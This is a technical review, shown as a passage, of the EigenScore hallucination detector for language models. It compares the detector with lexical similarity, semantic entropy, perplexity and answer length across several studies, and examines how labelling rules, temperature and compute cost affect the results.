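| "Who are you" in *Assassin's Creed 4* | Edward Kenway 10 | Edward Kenway 4, Connor 4, Ezio 1, Alexander Hamilton 1 | −2.67 → −1.68 |

With the detection threshold at −1.74, clipping turns the first and third cases into detections, but neither is a convincing success. The wine question asks for five states, yet its reference answer is just "Washington". The answer "California" is incomplete but not false, since California produces more wine than any other American state.

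The third case is worse. Edward Kenway is the character the player controls in the main story of *Assassin's Creed 4*, so the model's answer was sensible. It is labeled a hallucination because the reference answer is "third-person perspective", which fits another reading of the question. Connor and Ezio are the heroes of other games in the series, so clipping replaced six of ten good answers with bad ones. The paper counts this as an improvement, but it would be a false alarm for a user who wanted the character's name.

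Of the three, only "Freddie Mercury" is clearly wrong, and the score still does not flag it after clipping. Clipping changes one of the ten samples to the right singer, which suggests that the model had some information about her, but one different answer can't raise the score anywhere near the threshold. This question also had the most outliers of the paper's examples, so it should have been among the easiest for clipping to fix.

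These cases show that clipping can spread out the sampled answers even when the model's answer is good. They are compatible with the average gains, which come from thousands of questions and imply only that clipping improves the ranking of wrong and right answers overall. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the answers spread out in each group, or whether clipping changes the model's accuracy.

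### Would a higher temperature do the same?

Raising the temperature also makes answers vary more and could plausibly produce a similar gain without a memory bank. Suppose the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.99 on another, and each question has only one other possible answer. At a temperature of 0.5, both questions get ten identical answers 54% of the time, and in those cases a detector that counts distinct answers can't tell them apart. At a temperature of 1, this happens only 10% of the time. Some extra randomness from any source would break many of these ties, usually by giving the less certain question the higher count.

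Clipping can change the order of the candidate tokens, so with a top-k of 5 it can bring in a token from outside the original five. Changing the temperature can't do this because it preserves the order. Whether this difference helps in practice is unknown, because Chen and colleagues varied the temperature but did not compare a higher temperature with clipping. A fair test would raise the temperature without clipping until the answers varied as much on average as they do with clipping, and then compare the AUROCs.

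The available evidence suggests that many questions still get consistent answers even when a high temperature makes sampling very random. In a test on 50 questions with five answers each, Liu found that the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

In their work on diversity-oriented fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how temperature affects hallucination detection with semantic entropy, using three post-trained models and three datasets. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 increased the AUROC in five of the nine combinations and lowered it in four, and the average barely changed. At 1.2, with twelve answers instead of nine, the AUROC was higher than at 0.8 in only three combinations. These figures are noisy, since the AUROC of the unmodified Mistral model on SQuAD is 0.708 in one table and 0.653 in another.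 The comparisons also start at 0.8, so they don't rule out a gain from raising the temperature from the 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used.

### Training the model to vary its answers

In the same paper, Li and colleagues try the more thorough remedy of training the model to vary its answers. They took questions with known answers, had a language model write several paraphrases of each answer, and fine-tuned on all of them. In a DPO version, the preferred output is a varied list of paraphrases and the rejected output is a repetitive one. The training data vary only in wording, but the hope is that a model without a firm answer will also vary the content.

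This happened to some extent. With the threshold set so that 80% of right answers pass, the share of hallucinations that semantic entropy missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on Natural Questions and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the DPO version raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 on TriviaQA and from 0.676 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers didn't improve the AUROC on TriviaQA but raised it to 0.745 on Natural Questions, so the variety of the training answers doesn't explain the gain on Natural Questions.

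Two of their examples suggest that this remedy would not work well with EigenScore. Before training, the model correctly answered "Water." nine times when asked what electrolysis can turn into oxygen and hydrogen. It also wrongly answered "Orange." nine times when asked for the colour of the Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, which were white. After training, the electrolysis answers were all still about water, in phrases such as "Water molecules" and "Distilled water electrolysis for oxygen and hydrogen production". The uniform answers included deep blue, crimson and gold, and black and gold. Semantic entropy can in principle separate these two cases, since only the uniform answers vary much in meaning. But each list contains eight distinct strings out of nine, and EigenScore depends so heavily on the number of distinct strings that it might barely separate them. Li and colleagues did not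 test EigenScore on the fine-tuned models.

Training also changes the answers that users get. On TriviaQA, supervised fine-tuning on varied answers reduced LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%, although ordinary fine-tuning reduced it further, to 55.5%. The DPO version scored 69.5%. Letting the original model answer and using the fine-tuned one only to draw the samples would avoid this problem. When Li and colleagues tried this, the AUROC was higher than with the original model's own samples in only four of nine combinations, including all three for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

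## Comparisons with lexical similarity and semantic entropy

In the original experiments, EigenScore detected hallucinations clearly better than lexical similarity on three of four question sets and about equally well on the fourth. In later tests on instruction-tuned models, when a language model labelled the answers, semantic entropy did better than EigenScore, and answer length alone did almost as well. The older labels marked many long but correct answers as hallucinations, which helps any score that tends to rise with length.

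### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested three base models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, on four question sets. For CoQA and SQuAD, the model could read a passage containing the answer. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it had to rely on memory. With embedding similarity as the labelling rule, the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B were as follows, in per cent:

| Question set | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
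|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.1 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| SQuAD | 57.5 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 74.0 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 83.6 | 82.6 | 82.7 |

With the other two models, EigenScore scored 3.3 to 8.9 points higher than lexical similarity on the first three sets. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.1 points higher with LLaMA-13B and 2.1 higher with OPT-6.7B. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA with all three models, even though it needs only one answer. Most TriviaQA answers are one or two words long, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a plain average of token confidence works well for such simple answers.

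The table slightly favours EigenScore, because its figures include feature clipping and the others don't. Clipping also helps lexical similarity, so EigenScore's lead shrinks when both scores have it:

| Model and question set | Lead with no clipping | Lead with clipping for EigenScore only | Lead with clipping for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
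| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

EigenScore's average lead of about four points is still respectable, but much smaller than the paper's worked examples suggest. At the published thresholds, EigenScore correctly classifies ten of the eleven main examples, and lexical similarity only four. All eleven come from Natural Questions with LLaMA-7B, where the two methods' AUROCs over the whole set differ by less than three points.

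One of those examples does show a weakness of lexical similarity. Most of LLaMA-7B's replies about the Highway of Heroes follow the pattern "it starts in ... and ends in ...", so they share many words while naming different places. Their average overlap is 0.594, above the threshold of 0.489, so lexical similarity classifies the answer as reliable. EigenScore flags it as unreliable, but counting the distinct strings, of which there are nine, would flag it too.

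The original comparison with semantic entropy is much weaker evidence. It covers only CoQA, and Chen and colleagues copied semantic entropy's figures from an earlier paper by Duan and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. The AUROCs with embedding-similarity labels were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.3 | 72.8 |

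EigenScore's AUROC for LLaMA-7B with embedding-similarity labels is 71.2 here, but 80.4 in the main results. Part of the gap may come from the number of answers per question, which was five for the LLaMA models in this comparison instead of ten. The embedding-similarity rule probably differed too, because OPT-6.7B gave ten answers in both cases and its AUROC still fell from 76.5 to 71.9, while its AUROC with ROUGE-L labels was 77.5 both times. A lower cut-off for counting an answer as right would reduce the AUROC. In a separate test with LLaMA-7B, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced it from 80.4 to 75.9.

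### Stricter labels gave EigenScore a larger lead

Chen and colleagues also varied the labelling rule. The results for LLaMA-7B on CoQA show how much EigenScore's lead depends on it:

| An answer counts as right if | Lexical similarity | EigenScore | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L exceeds 0.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| ROUGE-L exceeds 0.5 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 |
| ROUGE-L exceeds 0.7 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 4.2 |
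| It matches the reference exactly | 76.1 | 83.0 | 6.9 |

A ROUGE-L cut-off limits how long a right answer can be. Suppose an answer of $n$ words contains the whole reference, which has $r$ words. Its ROUGE-L is $2r/(n+r)$, so it exceeds a cut-off $c$ only if

$$n < r\left(\frac{2}{c}-1\right)$$

When the reference is one word, an answer containing it is marked correct only if it has at most five words at a cut-off of 0.3, two at 0.5 and one at 0.7. Higher cut-offs therefore mislabel more correct but wordy answers as wrong, and some of EigenScore's apparent improvement could come from flagging these answers.

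Another explanation is that strict rules also correct some wrong labels. If the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" has a ROUGE-L of 0.5, which counts as right at a cut-off of 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7. Correcting such labels should help any reasonable detector. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 helped all four scores in the test, and length-normalised entropy gained 6.7 points, almost as much as EigenScore's 7.1. We can't tell the two explanations apart from these results alone.

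Using ROUGE-L to label answers as correct or incorrect can also favour lexical similarity, which is itself computed with ROUGE-L. Over the twelve combinations of model and question set in the main results, switching from embedding-similarity labels to ROUGE-L labels raised lexical similarity's AUROC by an average of 2.0 points and EigenScore's by only 0.1. EigenScore's average lead over lexical similarity fell from 4.4 points to 2.5, and it fell behind on TriviaQA with the two LLaMA models.

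### A re-evaluation with an LLM judge

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much the labels matter. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without SQuAD's passages. For each question, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.0 to compute the scores and one at 0.1 to grade. They graded that one answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge.

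The average AUROCs over the three question sets were as follows when the prompt asked for a brief answer but gave no examples:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in five of the six combinations of model and question set with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy is higher in all six with the judge's labels, by 5.3 to 9.8 points. The paper gives results for a single run, but each set has more than 3,600 questions, so the standard error of each AUROC should be about one point. Chance is very unlikely to explain such consistent differences.

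Changing the labels lowers EigenScore's result by 7.7 points with Llama and 16.1 with Mistral. Semantic entropy's result rises by 0.9 points with Llama and falls by 7.0 with Mistral. The paper's percentages are larger because they are relative to the lower of the two figures. For example, EigenScore's result with Mistral on Natural Questions falls from 0.873 to 0.669, which is 20.4 points, but the paper reports a drop of 30.4%.

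Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt changes the picture considerably:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.635 |

The examples show the model what format to use, so its answers look more like the references. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy's lead over EigenScore falls from 7.4 points to 2.7 for Llama and from 5.6 to 3.8 for Mistral. On Natural Questions with Llama, EigenScore leads by 1.4 points. Perplexity does better than both for Llama but poorly for Mistral, so how well a single answer's token probabilities work depends heavily on the model.

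Janiak and colleagues' set-up differs from the original in ways that could lower EigenScore's performance. They sample at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5, which makes a chat model's wording vary more but matches Farquhar and colleagues' setting for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues also don't mention feature clipping, but clipping added only about one point in the original experiments, not enough to close the gap.

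Their labels also count refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal contains no false claim. With the example questions in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions. A model that says ten times in the same words that it doesn't know gets a very low EigenScore, so these labels could make EigenScore and other consistency scores look worse than they are.

### Checking the labels against people

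The case against EigenScore depends on the judge being more accurate than ROUGE. To check this, Janiak and colleagues had three volunteers grade 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. The volunteers agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE.

These figures exaggerate the difference on ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues picked cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. The sample of 200 must also include some cases where they agreed, although the appendix implies that it doesn't. Both methods have a recall of 0.957, meaning that each finds 95.7% of the answers in the target class. If they had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have found each answer in that class, and their recalls would have added up to 1. Even with some agreements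 included, the sample can't be used to estimate how often ROUGE mislabels a typical answer.

The accuracy figures show more clearly that ROUGE is too strict. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 39.0% of Natural Questions correctly according to the judge's labels, but only 7.8% according to the ROUGE labels. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

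The fixed cut-off causes much of the trouble. When Janiak and colleagues ranked answers by ROUGE overlap instead of applying a cut-off, the AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings of their words, did worse, at 0.769 and 0.730. Chen and colleagues used a different embedding model for their similarity labels, but BERTScore's weaker result gives some reason to doubt that those labels were much more reliable than ROUGE.

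### Answer length as a competing detector

If ROUGE labels mostly penalise long answers, the length of the answer should predict them very well. Janiak and colleagues tested this by using length as a detector, with longer answers counting as more suspicious. They tried both the length of the graded answer and the average length of the ten samples. These are the average AUROCs without examples in the prompt:

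| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the graded answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

With ROUGE labels, the length of one answer beats EigenScore for both models, by 9.1 points for Mistral. Those labels largely reflected length, so this result doesn't show that length is a good way to detect falsehoods. With the judge's labels, EigenScore beats the average length by only 0.6 points for Llama and 1.1 for Mistral, while semantic entropy beats the same baseline by 8.0 and 6.7.

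With examples in the prompt, EigenScore scores 2.5 points higher than the average length for Llama but 1.9 points lower for Mistral. Another simple measure, the standard deviation of the ten lengths, scores 0.751 for Llama, slightly above EigenScore's 0.746, but only 0.610 for Mistral.

EigenScore rises steeply with answer length. Its correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. This is expected of a score that depends so much on exact repeats. Suppose two draws have a 90% chance of matching at each token as long as they have matched so far. Two-token answers will then be identical 81% of the time and twenty-token answers only 12% of the time, even though the model's uncertainty about the facts can be the same in both cases.

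The few-shot results fit this explanation too. Shorter answers should reduce both mislabelling and variation in wording, and EigenScore's drop when the judge's labels replace ROUGE's shrank from 7.7 points to 1.5 for Llama and from 16.1 to 6.6 for Mistral. Across all twelve combinations of model, question set and prompt, EigenScore tends to drop more where ROUGE rejects more answers that the judge accepts. The size of the drop has a correlation of 0.70 with the gap between the judge's accuracy figure and ROUGE's.

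Perplexity doesn't fit this explanation well. For Mistral, its correlation with length is −0.42, so longer answers tend to have lower perplexity. ROUGE labels should then give perplexity a low AUROC, but on Natural Questions it is 0.852. The software may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would turn an AUROC of 0.148 into 0.852. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, which supports this guess. If it is correct, perplexity's results for Mistral are even less useful than they look, because a user would not know in advance which direction to use. EigenScore's comparison with semantic entropy shouldn't be affected, since both have AUROCs well above 0.5 throughout.

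Wrong answers do tend to be longer, and not only because of flaws in the labels. Length alone has an AUROC of about 0.64 with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that an early error can lead to others. A detector can legitimately use length, but a user can measure it by counting tokens, without access to hidden states.

These results also cast doubt on other comparisons that rely on ROUGE. For example, Wang and colleagues found EigenScore and discrete semantic entropy nearly tied, but they used a stricter ROUGE-L cut-off than the one that already favoured EigenScore here. Semantic entropy might well have come out ahead if they had used a judge instead.

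### Two benchmarks from 2026

Janiak and colleagues did not include lexical similarity, but two larger benchmarks from 2026 do. Both differ from the original experiments in several respects:

| | Chen and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues | Li and colleagues (OpenHalDet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | base | instruction-tuned | instruction-tuned |
| Answers per question | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
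| Vector | last token | last token | average over saved tokens |
| Clipping | yes | none described | none described |
| Labels | text or embedding similarity | human annotators or an LLM judge | LLM judge |

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores, using LM-Polygraph's version of EigenScore. They tested the scores on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and two Llama 2 chat models across four tasks: answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, responding to questions about things that don't exist, and staying faithful to a supplied document. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations in the document task, and the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge the other three.

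EigenScore, semantic entropy, lexical similarity and perplexity are all outside the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, so the list doesn't show that EigenScore is worse than the other three. The list does include the number of tokens in the answer, which Agnimo and colleagues added as a baseline, and the answer's total negative log-probability, from which perplexity is computed after dividing by length. Both need only a single answer.

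The ranking depends heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the task, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. A score's overall rank, based on its average, is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on short factual questions, the setting for which Chen and colleagues designed EigenScore.

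Their analysis of length also shows how to check whether a score measures anything else. In the document task, the share of Llama-2-13b-chat's answers with hallucinations rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, token count is close to useless, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral, the total negative log-probability still reaches 0.64 to 0.75 there, so it contains information that length doesn't, but for both Llama models it falls to about chance or below. The same check on short factual questions would show how much of EigenScore's signal is independent of length.

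OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, allows a direct comparison. It covers 17 datasets and labels answers with GPT-4o-mini, leaving out refusals. These are the average AUROCs for its question-answering sets, in per cent:

| Model | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.0 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
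| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2 | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

EigenScore is below lexical similarity for all four models, by 0.2 to 6.5 points, and about level with semantic entropy. Perplexity is well ahead of both. The benchmark also covers seven other kinds of task, including summarisation, mathematics and code, for a total of 32 combinations of model and task type. Lexical similarity beats EigenScore in 25 of them and perplexity beats it in 24, while EigenScore beats semantic entropy in 18. EigenScore does best against lexical similarity on code generation, where it leads for three of the four models, including by 9.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

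Lexical similarity and EigenScore used the same five sampled answers, so the difference in their results comes from how they compare answers. But OpenHalDet's version of EigenScore uses different vectors from the original, and the original might have done better.

The benchmark's semantic entropy also seems unusually weak. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averages 62.5%, while Janiak and colleagues found an average of 76.0% with the same judge model. Using only five samples may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that two of the eight question-answering sets are multiple-choice. If the sampled answers are just "B" and "C", an entailment model has no statements to compare. Li and colleagues describe replacing the letters with the option text for another detector, but not for semantic entropy.

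OpenHalDet publishes more than 500 AUROCs for task types. Many are close to 50%, but none is below it. Some should fall slightly below 50% by chance, so this software too may report whichever direction of a score works better. If so, EigenScore's AUROCs for summarisation, between 50.1% and 54.5%, could include cases where a higher score went with correct answers.

### Combining EigenScore with other scores

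None of these four studies tests whether adding EigenScore to lexical similarity or semantic entropy improves detection. It could help even if it is weaker on its own, provided it catches errors that the others miss. Agnimo and colleagues measured how similarly their seven best scores ranked the answers, but EigenScore was not one of them, and they note that such correlations don't establish whether combining scores would work better.

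A direct test would be to train a small classifier on semantic entropy, lexical similarity, average length and the number of distinct strings, then add EigenScore and see whether the AUROC rises on new questions. The number of distinct strings is especially important to include because it reproduces nearly all of EigenScore's decisions in the published examples, and none of these studies uses it as a baseline.

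The gain is likely to be small. EigenScore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 to 0.89, so a straight-line fit on length accounts for 68% to 80% of its variance. The remaining variance could contain information that text-based scores miss, but the determinant gives little weight to the distances between hidden states when answers are short and often repeated.

In OpenHalDet too, a classifier trained on hidden states outperforms EigenScore. SAPLMA, which uses the hidden states of a single answer, has an average AUROC of 74% to 81% on the question-answering sets, compared with 59% to 64% for EigenScore. SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers from the same datasets. When such labels are available, training a similar classifier would probably help more than adding EigenScore to another sampling score.

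## What the score saves and what it still costs

EigenScore compares sampled answers with very little computation, because it replaces semantic entropy's entailment model with the determinant of a small matrix. But it requires as many samples as semantic entropy, and sampling usually takes more computation than comparison. It also requires hidden states, which users of commercial models usually can't see. A separate sentence encoder can instead produce vectors from the text alone, with little extra computation.

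### Published timings

Chen and colleagues timed EigenScore with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on an Nvidia A100 GPU, drawing ten answers per question. Clipping features and computing the score added about 0.06 seconds per question. The total time was close to that of lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy, since sampling takes up nearly all the time in all three methods. SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues' method, uses a second model to compare the answers and took about ten times as long.

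A second model needn't be that slow. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues use the version of SelfCheckGPT based on BERTScore, whose encoder usually has a few hundred million parameters, compared with seven billion for LLaMA-7B. Such an encoder should take less time to compare one short answer with ten others than LLaMA-7B takes to write them, so inefficient software may explain much of the gap. The timing comparison also omits semantic entropy.

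With long answers, INSIDE can be slower than SelfCheckGPT. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) measured 97.6 seconds per passage for INSIDE and 75.9 for SelfCheckGPT on a smaller GPU. These times include sampling, and a determinant takes a fraction of a second, so generating passages must have taken almost all of the 97.6 seconds. Li and colleagues likewise found in the OpenHalDet benchmark that methods that generate repeatedly consistently needed more computation than those that reuse data from a single answer.

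### Why ten answers take less time than ten runs

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. LLaMA-7B's weights take up about 13 GB at 16-bit precision, and an A100 needs roughly 7 to 9 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic takes far less time, so the processor is mostly idle. If the software generates ten answers in a batch, the GPU reads each weight once per step and uses it for all ten. It also has to process the question only once.

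Parallel sampling isn't finished until the longest answer is, and, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out, it needs more memory. A language model stores intermediate results for every token so that it can reuse them when processing later tokens. In LLaMA-7B these take about half a megabyte per token, so ten answers of 1,000 tokens need about 5 GB on top of the weights.

Batching also helps less on a busy server, which already fills its batches with other users' requests. API customers usually pay for each output token, so ten answers cost them about ten times as much as one. This may be why published estimates differ so much. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sampling takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, while the extended version of *Semantic Volume* counts it as one run of the model per question. The higher estimate is about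 right for someone who pays by the token, but the lower one is reasonable only for short answers on a GPU with spare capacity.

### How many entailment checks EigenScore avoids

Semantic entropy checks entailment in both directions for each pair of answers it compares. If ten answers all differ in meaning, it compares all 45 pairs, which takes the maximum of 90 checks. If all ten agree, it compares each new answer only with the first, which takes 18 checks across 9 pairs.

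In the earlier Australian example, with groups of 6, 3 and 1, semantic entropy has to check 12 to 22 pairs of answers, depending on their order. Skipping exact repeats leaves five different strings and 5 to 9 pairs to check. For the Stanley Cup question, all ten answers were identical, so skipping repeats leaves no pairs to check.

A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and DeBERTa-large has about 400 million parameters. If the question has 20 tokens and each answer has 100, generating ten answers with LLaMA-7B takes roughly 14 trillion operations, and running all 90 checks with DeBERTa-large takes roughly 17 trillion. The checks would probably still be faster, because the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. With a 70-billion-parameter model, generation would take ten times as many operations, while the number for the checks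 would stay the same.

EigenScore therefore saves the most when a small model gives many different, long answers. It also saves a lot when the entailment judge is a large model. For example, Kossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge sentence-length answers, where ten answers could require up to 90 calls.

Sentence embeddings, like hidden states, can be used to avoid these checks. In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) run each answer once through a sentence encoder and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. Ten answers need ten passes through the encoder, and the 45 cosines take almost no time. They report a 60-fold speed-up over entailment-based grouping for 200 answers, which form 19,900 pairs, but the gain would be much smaller for ten answers.

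### The number of answers and the temperature

Chen and colleagues varied the number of answers from 5 to 40, using LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions. Detection improved up to about 15 answers and then stayed roughly level. They recommend 20 as the best compromise between accuracy and computation, although they used 10 in their main experiments. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried 2 to 14 answers with Llama-2-13b-chat and found little improvement above 10.

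Sampling more answers should bring diminishing returns. Suppose the model gives a certain alternative answer 10% of the time. The chance of missing it is 59% with 5 samples, 35% with 10, 21% with 15 and 12% with 20. Going from 5 to 10 samples reduces that chance by 24 percentage points, while going from 15 to 20 reduces it by only 8.

Choosing a better temperature takes no extra computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, temperature had a large effect on detection and top-k had little. They recommend a temperature between 0.1 and 1 because consistency methods got worse above 1.

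A simplified case shows why both extremes are bad. Suppose each question has two possible answers of one token. On a question the model knows, their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and on one it doesn't know, they are 0.6 and 0.4. The chances that ten samples all agree are:

| Temperature | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.6% |
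| 2 | 38% | 0.3% |

Temperatures of 0.5 and 1 separate the two questions well. At 0.1 the samples usually agree on both questions, and at 2 they usually disagree on both, so neither temperature helps a detector distinguish them. Real questions have more than two possible answers, and those answers are several tokens long. Each token is another chance for two samples to diverge, so long answers probably call for a lower temperature than short ones.

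### Long answers and reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. If each trace has 5,000 tokens, sampling ten answers requires generating 50,000 tokens to check an answer that may be a single word.

EigenScore has a further problem here, because identical short answers have identical vectors only when everything before them is also identical. If the model reaches the same final answer after ten different traces, that answer has ten different vectors. None of the ten eigenvalues would then come entirely from α, so the score would rise even though the model never changed its answer.

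Lexical similarity and semantic entropy can avoid this by comparing only the final answers. EigenScore could instead use vectors from a second pass, in which the model reads the question and each final answer without the trace. This would take little compute, since the model reads a short text in one pass, but the vectors would no longer contain anything from the reasoning.

Such scores can still be useful for long answers. OpenHalDet includes two sets of school mathematics problems, for which the models write out their solutions. On these, its version of EigenScore has average AUROCs of 66.5% to 82.0% for the four models, compared with 59.4% to 64.5% on question answering. That version averages the hidden states over the whole answer instead of relying on the last token. Lexical similarity, which doesn't use hidden states, still did better for every model, by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

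### Getting the hidden states

Chen and colleagues call the need for internal data a critical limitation, because it rules out models available only through an API. The requirement is much easier to meet for a model with public weights. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 80 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.

The software that generates the answers doesn't have to save these vectors. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so one can generate the answers with any fast program and then run the finished texts through the model again to get the vectors. EigenScore's default vector comes from the middle layer, so this second pass can stop halfway through the network.

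The embeddings can also come from an open model that didn't write the answers. Sriramanan and colleagues did this with INSIDE, passing GPT-3's responses through Llama-2-7B, and obtained an AUROC of 59.0% on passages in which people had marked the errors. This is a poor test of the idea, though, because the passages came from an existing dataset and GPT-3 generated the extra responses separately. The score therefore measured GPT-3's consistency on the prompt, and not necessarily the uncertainty of whichever model wrote the passage.

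### A log-determinant from a sentence encoder

*Semantic Volume* doesn't use hidden states, so it works through an API. It draws 20 samples at a temperature of 1 and computes their sentence embeddings with a version of Qwen2-1.5B. It then reduces the embeddings to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis and takes their log-determinant.

Reducing the vectors to 20 dimensions improved the results, which is a little surprising. Twenty vectors span at most 20 dimensions, so a projection fitted to one question's vectors could preserve their volume exactly. The researchers presumably fitted the projection to many questions or subtracted a mean first, but the published formula includes neither step.

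The main experiment uses answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 2,500 correct answers and 2,500 hallucinations from each question set. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Score | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 79.7 | 68.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.9 | 64.9 |
| Lexical similarity | 73.3 | 62.4 |
| Log probabilities | 65.5 | 56.7 |

The lead over semantic entropy is well above the variation between the three repeated runs, but it's less clear how much of it would remain with better labels. An answer counted as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was below 0.3, the same cut-off that made EigenScore look better than semantic entropy in Janiak and colleagues' re-evaluation. In a check of 1,000 examples, human labels agreed with this rule 95.1% of the time, which suggests it was much more accurate here than for Mistral's wordy answers. But exact repeats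 were rare among the samples. Brief trivia answers usually repeat, so many of these were probably longer, and ROUGE tends to mislabel longer answers.

The advantage over lexical similarity also seems to depend on the model. When the researchers replaced the 1-billion-parameter model with Llama3-8B, Semantic Volume again had an AUROC of 79.7% and semantic entropy had 73.2%, but lexical similarity rose to 78.7%. A one-point improvement over simple word overlap is a weak reason to add an encoder.

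Still, the encoder adds little time. The extended version of *Semantic Volume* reports that embedding the TriviaQA set took about three minutes on an H100 GPU. If that covers 20 answers to each of 5,000 questions, it works out to 0.04 seconds per question. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.06 seconds comes from an older GPU and includes clipping, so the two aren't directly comparable, but both are small compared with the time sampling takes. In *Semantic Volume*'s tests on the related task of detecting ambiguous questions, larger encoders made almost no difference.

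SINdex also suggests that text embeddings can work, but the way it was evaluated weakens the evidence. The method groups answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95, multiplies each group's share by the average similarity within it, and computes an entropy over the results. Abdaljalil and colleagues report AUROCs 1.9 to 9.4 points higher than those of semantic entropy for all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. However, they used the same encoder and 0.95 cut-off to decide which answers were correct. If the encoder places a wordy but correct answer far from the reference answer, it probably also places it far from the shorter samples. The method would then get credit for flagging a correct answer.

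### Whether the model's own vectors are better

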